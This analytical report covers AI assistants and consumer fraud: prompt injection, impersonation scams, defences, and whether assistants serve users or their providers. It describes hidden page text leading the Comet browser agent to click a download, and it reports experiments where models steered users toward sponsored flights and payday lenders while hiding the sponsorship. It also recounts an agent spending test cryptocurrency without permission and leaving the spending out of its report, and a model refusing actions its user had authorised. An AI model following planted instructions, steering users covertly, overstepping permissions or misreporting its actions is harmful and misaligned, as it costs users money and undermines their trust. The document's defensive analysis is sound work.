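The customers' agents also tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good product. Scammers could exploit this without telling the agent any unusual lies, by using software to answer every enquiry immediately. All these models are more than a year old, and no real money was involved. The differences between the models suggest that a user's exposure depends heavily on which one the provider has chosen.

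### Prompt injection

A language model receives its user's request and the web page it is reading as text, and it cannot always tell which words are instructions from the user. A scammer can exploit this by hiding text in a page so that the model reads it but people don't see it. The scammer does not need a convincing story for the user, who may never see the page.

Guardio tried this on Comet with a message that seemed to come from a doctor's office and linked to blood test results. The link led to a page with a checkbox to prove the visitor was human. Hidden text told the agent that it could complete this step for the user by clicking a button. The agent clicked it, which downloaded a file. The file was harmless, but a criminal could have used malware.

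Guardio later led Comet into a phishing scam in under four minutes by exploiting AI browsers' reasoning about their own actions, according to NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam*. A scammer who can read why an agent rejected a page can use each failed attempt to improve the next.

Current models resist most planted instructions. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks, which are typed to the model, and 97.13 per cent of indirect attacks, which are placed in a web page, email or file. Indirect attacks matter more for a personal assistant, because scammers can email it but usually cannot type to it as its user. Cross also cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker extract data without the user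 doing anything.

A failure rate of 2.87 per cent is low for a single attack, but the risk adds up over a year of repeated attacks. If each attack had that chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure would be more than 50 per cent over 25 attacks and 95 per cent over 100.

Under Herley's targeting rule, if 2.87 per cent of agents fall for an attack, attacking every agent is profitable when the gain from each success is more than 34 times the cost of each attempt. If an attempt costs one cent, the scammer needs to gain more than 34 cents per success. If users refused nine out of ten of the resulting payments, that figure would rise to about $3.50, which is still less than the price of most purchases.

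The true risk could be higher or lower than the test result. Scammers can drop the attacks that fail and reuse those that work, and one successful text may work on every user of the same agent. But an agent that follows a planted instruction may still be unable to pay. OpenAI has also released newer models since that test. Dots now send different tasks to different models to save computing power, according to Forlini, so their resistance depends on which model reads the scammer's text.

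The programmer Willison argues that stopping 99 per cent of attacks is a failing grade in computer security, because attackers will keep looking for the 1 per cent that work. Willison quotes OpenAI's security chief, who called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem". OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* still warns users that the industry's safeguards do not fully address the problem.

### Scammers who pose as the assistant

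A scammer can also impersonate the agent without tampering with it. The fake "Microsoft Help Desk" and the fake Norton email both worked by imitating a company that the victim expected to protect them. As people come to rely on Dots or Muse, an obvious next version would be a fake message saying that the assistant has blocked a suspicious payment and needs the user to confirm their details.

This deception can work without any flaw in the AI, and the real agent may not be involved in the conversation at all. It may be especially easy when users talk to the agent in an app where strangers can also message them. Muse, for example, works through WhatsApp, where a scammer can open a new chat under a similar name and picture. None of the experiments above measured how often users would be fooled by this.

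The best protection is to make genuine approval requests hard to imitate. If an agent always asks for approval inside its own app, the user can ignore requests that arrive anywhere else. The user still has to remember this under pressure, and a scammer on the phone can invent a reason for an exception. An agent that monitors incoming messages could also flag any sender who uses the agent's name, which is easier than recognising scams in general.

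### What each defence costs the user

OpenAI compares prompt injection to deceiving human employees, and tries to limit the damage even when an attack succeeds. A company does the same when it requires a manager to approve large refunds. The table shows what four such limits would stop and the drawbacks for the user.

| | Most useful against | Does little against | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
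| Approval for new payees | Purchases the user never requested | Fake shops selling what the user wants | An interruption for each new shop or person |
| Spending cap | Large single thefts | Repeated small thefts, unless the cap covers a total | The user must handle rent, flights and other large payments |
| Separating reading from paying | Planted instructions | False prices and account numbers | The agent cannot act freely on an email or web page |
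| Paying only verified merchants | Fake shops | Dishonest sellers who pass the check | No payments to many small shops and individuals |

Asking the user to approve purchases would have exposed one caused by a planted instruction, because the user would have seen something they never asked for. It might not have helped with the fake Walmart, since the user wanted an Apple Watch and the approval screen would have shown one. The user would have had to notice who was receiving the money.

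If users properly check every purchase the assistant asks about, 20 seconds on each of 100 purchases a year adds up to 33 minutes, or about $11 at $20 an hour. But OpenAI notes that frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking. Asking only about new payees would interrupt users less, and they might read each request more carefully. However, this would not catch a scammer who has taken over a familiar seller's account.

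A spending cap limits the loss no matter how the scammer deceives the agent. The cap should cover weekly or monthly totals as well as single payments, since a $50 limit per purchase does not prevent 20 purchases of $49.

A more fundamental change is to separate reading from paying. Suppose a plumber emails an invoice. One model reads the email but has no access to any account, and it can pass on only a few fixed items, such as the amount, the due date and the account number. Ordinary software checks that the amount is a number and the date is a date, so an instruction planted in the email can't pass through those fields. A second model, which can prepare a payment, receives the items but never the email.

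The scammer can still put a false account number on the invoice, so the user must also confirm the new payee. The separation rules out some of the most useful requests, such as "deal with whatever this email needs", because the agent would have to take its instructions from the email. OpenAI advises users to apply a milder form of this restriction by giving agents specific tasks instead of broad authority over their inbox.

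ChatGPT Wallet and Muse instead keep payment details separate from the agent. In Guardio's test, the fake shop received the user's real card details and could have charged the card again. A substitute number that works for only one purchase would limit the theft to the price of the watch. But a hijacked agent can still propose the wrong purchase without knowing the card number. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before a Dot acts, which could catch some of these purchases.

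Limiting the agent to verified merchants is the most direct defence against fake shops, but a strict list would exclude a local bakery and most people selling a used bicycle. OpenAI points out that a link to a trusted site can also redirect the agent elsewhere, so the agent must check the page where it ends up. The verification system that OpenAI asks shops to adopt for ChatGPT Wallet helps a shop recognise a genuine agent, but does not help an agent check whether a shop is genuine. Pogorelec adds that shops' fraud filters may reject honest purchases by agents, which is another drawback for the user.

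How the agent pays also affects how easily a scammer can collect and keep the money. The user can dispute a card payment, and the scammer needs a merchant account to receive one. If the agent paid from a cryptocurrency wallet instead, the scammer would face neither obstacle.

### When an assistant loses more than it saves

An assistant's effect on its user's money is

net saving = losses avoided − losses introduced

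For an agent that can pay, the losses introduced by scammers are roughly

n × q × u × V

where n is the number of attacks the agent meets in a year, q is the share that deceive or hijack it, u is the share of the resulting payments that get past the user's approval and other checks, and V is the average loss from each.

Suppose an assistant prevents half of its user's scam losses. It would save the user $59 a year at the FTC's lower estimate of about $117 lost per American adult, and $365 at the upper estimate of about $730. Suppose also that an assistant able to make payments faces 100 attacks a year, that 2.87 per cent succeed, and that each success costs the user $100. The attacks would then cost the user $287 a year. Someone who received 50 messages a day, one in 200 of them a scam, would get close to 100 scam messages a year, and scammers could add hidden instructions to all of them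 for almost no money.

| | Losses introduced | Net saving, lower estimate | Net saving, upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only warn | $0 | $59 | $365 |
| Pays without asking | $287 | –$228 | $78 |
| Pays without asking, up to $20 per theft | $57 | $2 | $308 |
| Pays after approval that stops nine in ten thefts | $29 | $30 | $336 |

At the lower estimate, the same detector saves its user money if it can only warn. If it can also pay without asking, it loses nearly four times as much as it saves, and would break even at about 20 attacks a year. At the upper estimate, even the version that can pay without asking saves money overall, so whether this version saves or loses money depends partly on how many scam losses people fail to report.

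Zero is a slightly generous figure for an assistant that can only warn, because its user may become less careful and trust any message it does not flag. This carelessness would cancel out the assistant's whole benefit only if it doubled the losses that the assistant fails to prevent. Because the assistant cannot make payments, a scammer who plants an instruction for it to read still has to persuade the user to pay.

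Users vary widely around these averages. Someone likely to lose $2,000 a year would save $1,000 and could gain even from the unrestricted agent. But the approval step probably works worst for that person, because someone who believes a scammer on the phone may approve whatever the scammer wants. Approval by a trusted relative might work better, but it would mean more delay and less privacy.

Agents can also lose money without any scammer. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. Such mistakes would be losses for a user, but they do not make fraud more profitable.

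Money that scammers take through the agent makes fraud more profitable, but users may accept the losses because the agent saves them time. If it saves eight minutes on each of 100 purchases, that time is worth about $267 at $20 an hour. At the lower estimate, scammers take $228 more from the user of the unrestricted agent than they would have without it, so the user is still about $39 better off overall.

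## Whether the assistant serves its user or its provider

Even an assistant that no scammer can fool may let its user down if its provider earns money from advertisers, from commissions on what the user buys, or from handling the payment. Each of these gives the provider a reason to let through a purchase that the user would be better off without.

### What loyalty requires

Consumer Reports' *Engineering "Loyalty By Design" In Agentic Systems* uses the quoted phrase to mean assurances that an agent serves its user's interests above all others. Such an agent acts in ways the user can understand and expect, and hidden kickbacks do not influence it. Consumer Reports applies the idea to the organisation behind the agent as well as the software, because the organisation writes the agent's instructions, holds the user's data and chooses how to make money. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal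 Agents* describes a project in which Consumer Reports and Stanford researchers are building prototypes.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), also from Stanford, proposes legal duties for the companies that develop and run agents. The companies would have to disclose payments from other businesses, avoid steering users towards partners at the users' expense, use what the agent learns only to carry out the user's instructions, and get consent before high-stakes actions. To protect against fraud, an assistant must also warn users even when that loses the provider a sale. The table shows how an assistant could fall short.

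| Requirement | Example of a breach |
|---|---|
| No hidden payments | A lender secretly pays for the agent to suggest its loans to people short of money |
| No steering towards partners | The agent buys from a partner although another shop is cheaper |
| Data used only for the user | The provider sells a list of users who seem confused about their finances |
| Choices the user can check | The agent reports the offer it chose but not those it rejected |
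| Warnings even at the provider's expense | The agent keeps quiet about a doubtful shop that pays commission |

### Why disloyalty is hard to see

In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and chooses the $450 offer because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user gets the right item within budget and has no reason to suspect anything.

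The provider may not know how much its users lose either. *TourMart* (2026), which presents an audit tool for AI travel agents, points out that companies usually test changes by counting bookings. Bookings can rise because travellers get better trips or because the agent steers them towards worse ones that pay more commission. No travel platform publishes a measure that separates the two.

If users cannot tell whether an assistant is loyal to them, they will not pay extra for loyalty, and a loyal provider gives up commissions for nothing. Providers have some reason to warn users, because cheated customers may leave, but that reason is often too weak. Suppose an assistant would earn its provider a $10 commission on a $500 purchase, and a warning would send the user to a shop that pays no commission, taking up $5 worth of the user's time. The user benefits from the warning if the first shop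 has more than a 1 per cent chance of being fraudulent. If every cheated user cancelled a $240 subscription, the provider would profit from warning only if that chance were above about 4 per cent. If only one in four blamed the assistant and left, the threshold would be about 17 per cent. The provider of a free assistant loses even less when a user leaves. Platforms that earn money from scam advertising face a similar conflict.

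### Experiments on sponsored steering

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged but did not order each model to favour certain airlines. When a user asked for a recommendation and the options were a sponsored flight and another at about half the price, 18 models recommended the sponsored one more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

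In a second test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights, so checking an assistant's facts would not have exposed the steering.

In a third test, the user was in serious financial trouble and the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested one, while the other models in the published results did so at least 60 per cent of the time. Yet Claude had hidden the sponsorship of flights in nearly every case, so good behaviour in one situation does not guarantee it in another. Wu and colleagues did not test whether a sponsored assistant would withhold a scam warning. The loan test comes closest, because a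 loyal assistant would have advised against the product it was told to promote.

These experiments show what a company could get a model to do, not what any chatbot on the market does, and providers have since released newer models. But the conflict is no longer hypothetical, because OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. Telling a model to be loyal may not be enough. When Wu and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, both recommended sponsored flights more often in most cases, frequently over 90 per cent of the time.

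Users can sometimes resist steering by changing how they ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, adding a sentence to the user's message that asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent for the open models and from 53 per cent to zero for OpenAI's. This probably overstates the benefit of a table, because the unsponsored flight was always cheaper, so asking for the cheapest flight nearly gave the model the answer. The paper did not test the added sentence on payday loans, which the open models promoted 96 per cent of the time and OpenAI's models every time.

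Few people would think to add such a sentence, because few notice steering. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people used either a search page or a chatbot to choose an e-book from a catalogue. A random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". Afterwards, they said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column gives their average accuracy, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

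| | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. This is a problem for proposals that rely on disclosure. For example, Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* asks policymakers to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when they don't.

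The experiment did not show that people ended up with books they valued less. When offered $1 for their book, people the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. But sponsorship was assigned at random, so the sponsored books were as good as the rest. If a scammer sponsored a fake investment fund and the chatbot was just as persuasive, users who followed its advice would lose all the money they put in. People may well be harder to persuade when their savings are at stake, and an experiment with free e-books cannot test that.

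An assistant might also steer people through the questions it chooses to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this with simulated shoppers. A label on the recommended product would not reveal this steering.

### Legal duties

The law requires doctors, lawyers and accountants to treat their clients with care, confidentiality and loyalty. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed making companies such as Facebook and Google "information fiduciaries" with similar duties. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to put another person's interests first.

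Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that imposing fiduciary duties on online platforms would work. According to *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), which takes the other side, they argue that these duties could solve only a small fraction of the problems with platforms, and would either undercut directors' duties to shareholders or weaken the meaning of fiduciary duty. They also fear that the duties would make people complacent about platforms' power and lead governments to give up on stronger regulation.

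Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a narrower duty as a partial answer. It would apply only while an agent carries out a task the user has delegated, and would begin in finance and healthcare, where companies already balance duties to clients and shareholders. An advertising company would not have to put users first in everything it does, but it would keep its advertising business and therefore the temptation to steer users.

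Enforcement would also be difficult. Users cannot see most breaches, and someone who overpays by $25 is unlikely to sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want regulators involved. An American bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require providers to register with the FTC and would prohibit agents from benefiting at their users' expense, but it was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

A provider could accept such duties in its contract without waiting for a law. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. Paying for a better plan generally did not change this. Even Consumer Reports' user agreement disclaims any fiduciary relationship with its users. By contrast, companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because lawyers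 need this to protect their clients' legal privilege and know to demand it.

### Agents from independent providers

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, would rather platforms had no control over the agent. An "agent advocate" would represent only its user, who would control its actions and data. The paper calls for public access to computing power and capable models, common technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from blocking these agents.

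They acknowledge that the companies building agent advocates would face commercial temptations too, and might stop siding with users once they had enough of them. Many people may also prefer the convenience of an agent from a company they already use. Independence also makes fraud protection harder. Google and Apple can monitor calls and interrupt payments because they control the phone's operating system, and an independent agent would need their permission to do the same.

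A non-profit or an organisation owned by its users would have no shareholders but would still need income. Consumer Reports suggests that loyalty could distinguish public-interest providers from others. Alex "Sandy" Pentland, who leads the Stanford initiative that commissioned Greenwood's work, is working with Consumer Reports to find ways to make agents loyal. Small providers would be at a disadvantage in learning about new scams. In the earlier example, about 200 people lose money before a provider receives the ten reports it needs to block a scam. That is one in 500 users at a service with 100,000 members, but only one in 500,000 at a service with 100 million. A small provider would therefore need larger ones to share their reports.

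Running an open model on the user's own device would prevent a provider from reading the user's messages or changing the model without notice. Kapoor and colleagues thought in 2025 that capable on-device agents would be infeasible for some time, although Android already detects scam calls on the phone itself. However, an open model does not necessarily serve its user. Those that Maier and colleagues tested followed the sponsor's instructions nearly half the time, so it matters who writes the instructions. Scammers can also download the same model and practise against it in private.

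### Outside testing

Testers can detect a disloyal assistant by posing as ordinary users and comparing its recommendations with the best available offers. Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini, an old model, a contract setting out its duties and tested it in 47 situations. The model met the overall standard in 33 of the 40 consumer cases. In some of the others, it refused to do things the user had authorised, which is also a failure to serve the user.

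The model passed all three tests of whether a seller's payments would influence it, but a model that was influenced 30 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-three chance of passing them all. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching an assistant that steers one request in 100 towards a paying seller, testers would need about 300 requests. These would cost little, but the testers would have to use accounts that the provider could not recognise as test accounts, and repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions changed.

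Testing seems the most useful place to start, because the other remedies depend on it. A regulator needs evidence of steering to enforce a legal duty, and users need the same evidence to tell whether an agent advertised as independent really is.

### When the user insists on paying a scammer

A loyal assistant usually follows its user's instructions, but a deceived user gives instructions that defeat their own goals. Consumer Reports' published standard for financial AI requires products to put the consumer's financial interests first, but also gives consumers the right to override what the AI does for them. These principles conflict when a user overrides a warning and sends money to a fake prosecutor. Asking for consent does not help, because the victim will give it.

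An assistant should treat a user who misunderstands the facts differently from one who accepts a risk. If someone buys a speculative share after reading a warning, a loyal assistant should carry out that choice. Someone who moves their savings to a scammer's "safe account" wants to keep the money but would lose it by making the payment. The assistant can rarely be sure which case it faces, so its response should depend on how likely a scam is and how much an intervention would burden an honest payer.

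Suppose the payment is $5,000, and a one-day delay costs an honest payer $20 and leads half of deceived users to change their minds. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of a scam is above 0.8 per cent. If a refusal costs an honest payer $1,000, for example because a purchase falls through, refusing is worthwhile only if the chance of a scam is above about 17 per cent, even assuming that a refusal always prevents the loss. In practice it won't always do so, because the user can make the payment through the bank's own app.

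An assistant can therefore delay a payment on fairly weak evidence of fraud, but should refuse to make it only when the evidence is strong. Even then, it should not lock users out of their accounts. Some victims will still send the money themselves and lose it, but an assistant that could block every payment would do great harm when it was wrong or when someone hijacked it.

Users could decide in advance whom the assistant may alert. For example, someone might ask it to hold any payment over $2,000 to a new payee and call their daughter. Changes to this rule should take a day to take effect, so that a scammer cannot get it removed during a phone call. The alert needs to include only the amount and the reason for concern, not the user's messages. The user should also be able to choose a friend or the bank, since a relative may be the one taking the money. A bank can check the receiving account's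 history and delay the transfer, but it may also freeze an honest customer's account after a false alarm.

Alerting someone without the user's permission is harder to defend. It might save a victim's retirement fund, but it would disclose private information. Users who feared that their assistant would report them might also tell it less, and it would then catch fewer scams.

### The privacy cost

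An assistant that sees a user's emails, phone calls and payments together also learns things the user never meant to tell anyone. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to many parts of someone's life could infer illness, cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status. Signs of cognitive decline would help an assistant decide when to be more careful, but they would also be extremely valuable to a scammer because they would help find viable targets.

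Information can leak through ordinary shopping too. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) argues that sellers can infer the most a buyer would pay from how the buyer's agent describes the buyer, even if the agent never states that price.

In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025), an essay for the magazine IEEE Security & Privacy, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that AI assistants need integrity as well as privacy. Integrity means that data are accurate and nobody has improperly changed them. Schneier thinks current assistants lack basic integrity controls, work from incomplete or wrong information about their users, and give those users no standard way to correct it.

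Keeping false information out of an assistant's notes can matter as much for preventing fraud as keeping the notes private. If a scammer plants a false note that the user's landlord has changed banks, the assistant may later tell the user that a payment to the scammer's account is legitimate. Encrypting the note wouldn't prevent this, because encryption doesn't check whether a note is true.

Schneier proposes keeping personal data in a store separate from the AI systems that use it. Users would decide which data each system could see, check who had viewed them, and withdraw access. The store would have to work with different models, prove that its data were accurate, resist tampering and theft, and be easy to use. Schneier works for Inrupt, a company developing technology of this kind, so he has a stake in the idea.

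A separate store would make it easier to leave a disloyal provider, because users could take their history with them. But it would also put a lot of sensitive information in one place, and a scammer could trick the user into granting access to it. Collecting less information is a simpler protection. An assistant could scan messages on the phone, ignore known contacts, and keep a short summary of a suspicious conversation instead of a permanent copy.

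### Who gets a loyal assistant

Older Americans are less than half as likely as adults in general to have used AI to spot a scam (16 per cent against 36), but lack of interest does not seem to explain the gap. In the September 2025 survey that OpenAI published, older people were more worried about scams (78 per cent against 68), and almost as many said they would be likely to use a free, simple tool (64 per cent against 67). The survey covered 1,034 adults, so the figures for older people are less precise, and people often say they would use tools they never try.

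"Free" and "simple" are both important conditions. An assistant that costs $240 a year and prevents half of its user's scam losses pays for itself only if the user would otherwise lose more than $480 a year on average. Someone with $2,000 in savings and a 10 per cent chance each year of losing it all has an expected loss of $200 a year, so the assistant would save them $100 a year on average. By that calculation they should not buy it, even though losing their savings could leave them unable to pay the rent.

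Advertising can make an assistant free, but it may also make it less likely to serve its user's interests. Wu and colleagues raise this objection to the argument that adverts make AI more accessible. If people with money buy versions without adverts, poorer users will be left with the assistants whose providers have the strongest incentive to steer them. The payday loan results suggest that this could seriously harm someone in debt.

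Users need skill because most current protections depend on them to ask a question, change a setting or recognise when they are being steered. OpenAI and AARP, an organisation for older Americans, are offering training in using ChatGPT to check for scams. This can help those who take part, but protection that is on by default requires no skill.

Language could divide people in a similar way. Suppose an assistant stops 80 per cent of scams in English but only 50 per cent in a language it was trained on less. The chance that it stops five scams in a row is then 33 per cent for an English speaker and 3 per cent for a speaker of the other language. Scammers can usually tell what language someone speaks, and AI has made translation cheap, so they could target speakers of languages that assistants handle poorly. Providers could reveal such gaps by publishing detection and false-alarm rates for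 each language.

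## Why people and companies spend too little on fraud defence

Even a good assistant protects only the people who choose to have one, and judging by reported losses, many people would be right not to pay for one. Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, or about $60 per adult. The FTC's estimates for 2024, which include unreported losses, range from about $117 to $730 per adult.

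### One person's accounts

An assistant pays for itself if

share of losses prevented > yearly cost ÷ expected yearly loss

The cost includes time spent on false alarms. Someone who receives 50 messages a day and has a detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate sees about 180 false alarms a year. If their time is worth $20 an hour, reading each one for five seconds costs about $5 a year, and calling the bank for five minutes each time costs about $300. The table shows what share of the user's losses different products would have to prevent.

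| | Yearly cost | If the user would lose $60 | $117 | $730 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free phone feature, five seconds per false alarm | $5 | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| Free phone feature, five minutes per false alarm | $300 | Cannot pay | Cannot pay | 41% |
| $20-a-month assistant, bought only to stop fraud | $245 | Cannot pay | Cannot pay | 34% |
| The same assistant, if its other uses are worth $216 a year | $29 | 48% | 25% | 4% |

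Nobody has measured what share of losses an assistant prevents. If it prevented half, the free feature with short warnings would be well worth using at every estimate, but a subscription bought only to stop fraud would be worth its price only at the highest estimate. Most people who pay $20 a month are probably closer to the case in the last row, because they want the assistant mainly for other work.

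The risk of losing money to fraud varies widely from person to person. An average loss of $60 could mean that one person in 100 loses $6,000 and the other 99 lose nothing. For someone with ten times the average risk, the subscription could be worth its full price if it prevented 41 per cent of their losses, even on the reported figures. But few people know that they are at high risk, and someone who has never lost money to a scammer has little reason to suspect it.

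### When ignoring security advice makes sense

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argued that users were rational to ignore security advice, because following it burdened them more than the attacks did. Security experts have often blamed carelessness instead.

Suppose an attack hits 1 per cent of users a year and each victim spends ten hours dealing with it. That averages six minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes each user longer than a second a day to follow uses more time than the attack does, even if it prevents every attack.

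Herley compared the time users lose to phishing with the time it takes to follow the advice to check web addresses. Phishing caught about 0.37 per cent of American users a year, so if each victim lost ten hours, the average user lost 2.2 minutes. Checking addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes, or 164 times as long. Phishing losses averaged 33 cents per user. The case for heeding browser warnings about faulty security certificates was even weaker, since Herley could find no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anybody from harm. Banks also refunded most stolen money, so a careful customer was often saving the bank's money.

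That last point does not hold for authorised fraud in the United States, where the victim usually bears the loss. The sums are also larger now. At $20 an hour, an annual loss of $60 equals three hours of a person's time, or about 30 seconds a day, and an annual loss of $730 equals six minutes a day. These figures cover all fraud, while Herley's covered only phishing, but they justify spending far more time on useful precautions than his 33 cents did.

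Herley compares the cost of following advice with the losses people suffer now. This is the right test for new advice, but it is less reliable for precautions people already take, because those precautions may be partly why losses are low. If everyone stopped checking who was calling, more people would be worth targeting and scammers would call more often.

An assistant removes most of the effort Herley was worried about. It reads all 50 messages a day, so the user has to read only the warnings. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and five seconds per warning, false alarms take the user about 2.5 seconds a day instead of a minute. The warnings also fit Herley's recommendation to direct security education at the people most at risk, since a warning during a suspicious call interrupts only the person on that call.

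Herley compares users' attention to a common pasture that security advisers overgraze, because their advice takes up users' time rather than their own. Scam warnings could overuse attention in the same way. If a person's phone, browser, bank and chatbot each raise a false alarm every other day, the person sees an average of two a day and may start dismissing all warnings. One assistant that combined the four sources could warn less often, but each company has a reason to keep showing its own warnings, if only to be able to say that it warned the customer.

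### Benefits that go to other people

The calculation so far counts only the user's own savings. In the earlier adoption example, when the protected share of viable people rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the newly protected people get about four-fifths of the benefit. The rest goes to other people, but this externality alone would not make the newly protected spend far too little on defence.

Reporting a scam mostly benefits other people. In the earlier example, where one victim in 20 reports a new scam and the provider needs ten reports to block it, each additional report means about 20 fewer victims before the block. If each would have lost $300, the report saves other people $6,000. The person who files it spends perhaps ten minutes and gets nothing back. This may be one reason so few victims of small frauds complain, along with embarrassment and the belief that nobody will act.

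In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design. One of their examples was bank card and cash machine fraud. American banks had to refund a customer who disputed a withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually reply that the system was secure and the customer must be mistaken. The British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud, perhaps because staff who could dismiss complaints became careless.

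How much people underspend also depends on how their efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases. Security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts in the total-effort case, on the lowest individual effort in the weakest-link case, and on the highest in the best-shot case.

Suppose nine people would each gain $400 if a shared defence worked. A unit of effort costs $100, and F units give the defence a chance of F/(1 + F) of working. The first unit raises the chance from zero to 50 per cent. A second would raise it to 67 per cent, which is worth $67 to each person and $600 to the group. Nobody will pay $100 for a gain of $67, so the effort stops at one unit, although five would be best for the group.

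| | Example in fraud | What people do separately | What would be best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Reporting new scams | 1 unit in total; works 50% of the time | 5 units in total; 83% |
| Best shot | Getting a fake website closed | 1 unit from one person; 50% | 5 units from one person; 83% |
| Weakest link, equal costs | Staff who can each approve a payment | At best, 1 unit each; 50% | The same |
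| Weakest link, one person's effort costs $400 a unit | The same, with one overworked employee | Nothing; 0% | 0.73 units each; 42% |

In the total-effort and best-shot cases, the shortfall grows with the size of the group. With 100 people instead of nine, the best amount of effort rises to 19 units, but people acting separately still supply one. In the weakest-link case, the shortfall comes from differences between people. If one of the nine will approve anything, the other eight have no reason to be careful, though they would gain by paying for that person's training.

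Varian also considers an attacker. In a simple model where only the difference between the two sides' efforts counts, the side with more to gain per dollar of effort wins. This should favour the defence against fraud, because a victim loses more than the scammer keeps. In the money mule example, the victim lost $9,000 and the thief kept $8,100. If effort costs both sides the same, a defender who cares about the whole $9,000 can make the thief give up. But if the defender is a company that would lose only $90 in goodwill, the thief has 90 times as much at stake and carries on.

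People can also protect themselves in ways that do nothing for anyone else. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) models people choosing between protection, which makes a successful attack less likely, and self-insurance, which reduces their own loss if an attack succeeds. Suppose 100 people each expect to lose $100. If they all spent $10 on a shared defence, each would lose $50 less. If only one person spent $10 on it, each would lose only 50 cents less, but that person could instead buy $10 of insurance that saved them $20. Each person sensibly buys the insurance, and nobody builds the shared defence. Insurance that refunds victims also does not reduce the scammer's profit.

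*Secure or Insure?* adds a case in which the attacker strikes only the least protected person. In that case, people usually spend more than is best for the group, because each tries to stay slightly better protected than someone else.

### Too much private defence, too little shared detection

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) combines these two problems in a model where an attacker and a defender both invest in AI. The attacker's investment strengthens attacks and also reduces the defender's advantage, because attackers adapt to whatever defences they meet. Bono calls the second effect the adversarial discount. It grows as the defender installs more defences, because the defender then has more advantage to lose.

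The model's main result concerns a defender who must watch several places at once. When the defender has to divide a fixed capacity for checking signals equally between N places, the attacker's initial advantage is

αN ÷ [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))]

Here α measures how effective AI is for attack, δ₀ how effective it is for defence, and s how much information the defender can process. γ is the share of what the defender learns in one place that helps in the others. When the expression is above 1, an extra unit of attack has more effect than an extra unit of defence.

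Suppose a person has five places to watch (email, texts, calls, social media and a bank account), and the attacker's advantage in a single place would be 0.5. If the five defences share no information, the advantage is 2.5. It falls to 0.83 if half of what is learned in each place helps defend the others, and to 0.5 if all of it does. This formalises the case for an assistant that can see the message, the call and the payment together. However, the example assumes that capacity is scarce, and Bono notes that automated systems may be able to watch additional places at little cost. If capacity grew in proportion to the number of places, the advantage would stay at 0.5 even with no sharing.

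Bono then considers an attacker who can choose among many defenders and picks the one with the highest expected payoff. Each defender's spending pushes the attacker towards someone else, so defenders spend too much on private protection. They also contribute too little to shared detection, because each pays the full cost of contributing and gets only a small part of the benefit. Bono argues for the claim about shared detection by analogy with the single-defender model and the standard theory of public goods. He calls the combined result a conjecture that he has not derived for many defenders.

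The first claim holds only if blocked attacks move to other victims instead of stopping, as they did in the earlier example of the gang with 1,000 stolen passwords and too few money mules. If 500 of those account holders each bought a $240 assistant, they would spend $120,000 in total and the gang would steal just as much. Where scammers face no such limit, each assistant reduces the total stolen. Most ordinary people spend almost nothing on fraud protection, so overspending is more plausible for companies and wealthy individuals whom criminals single out.

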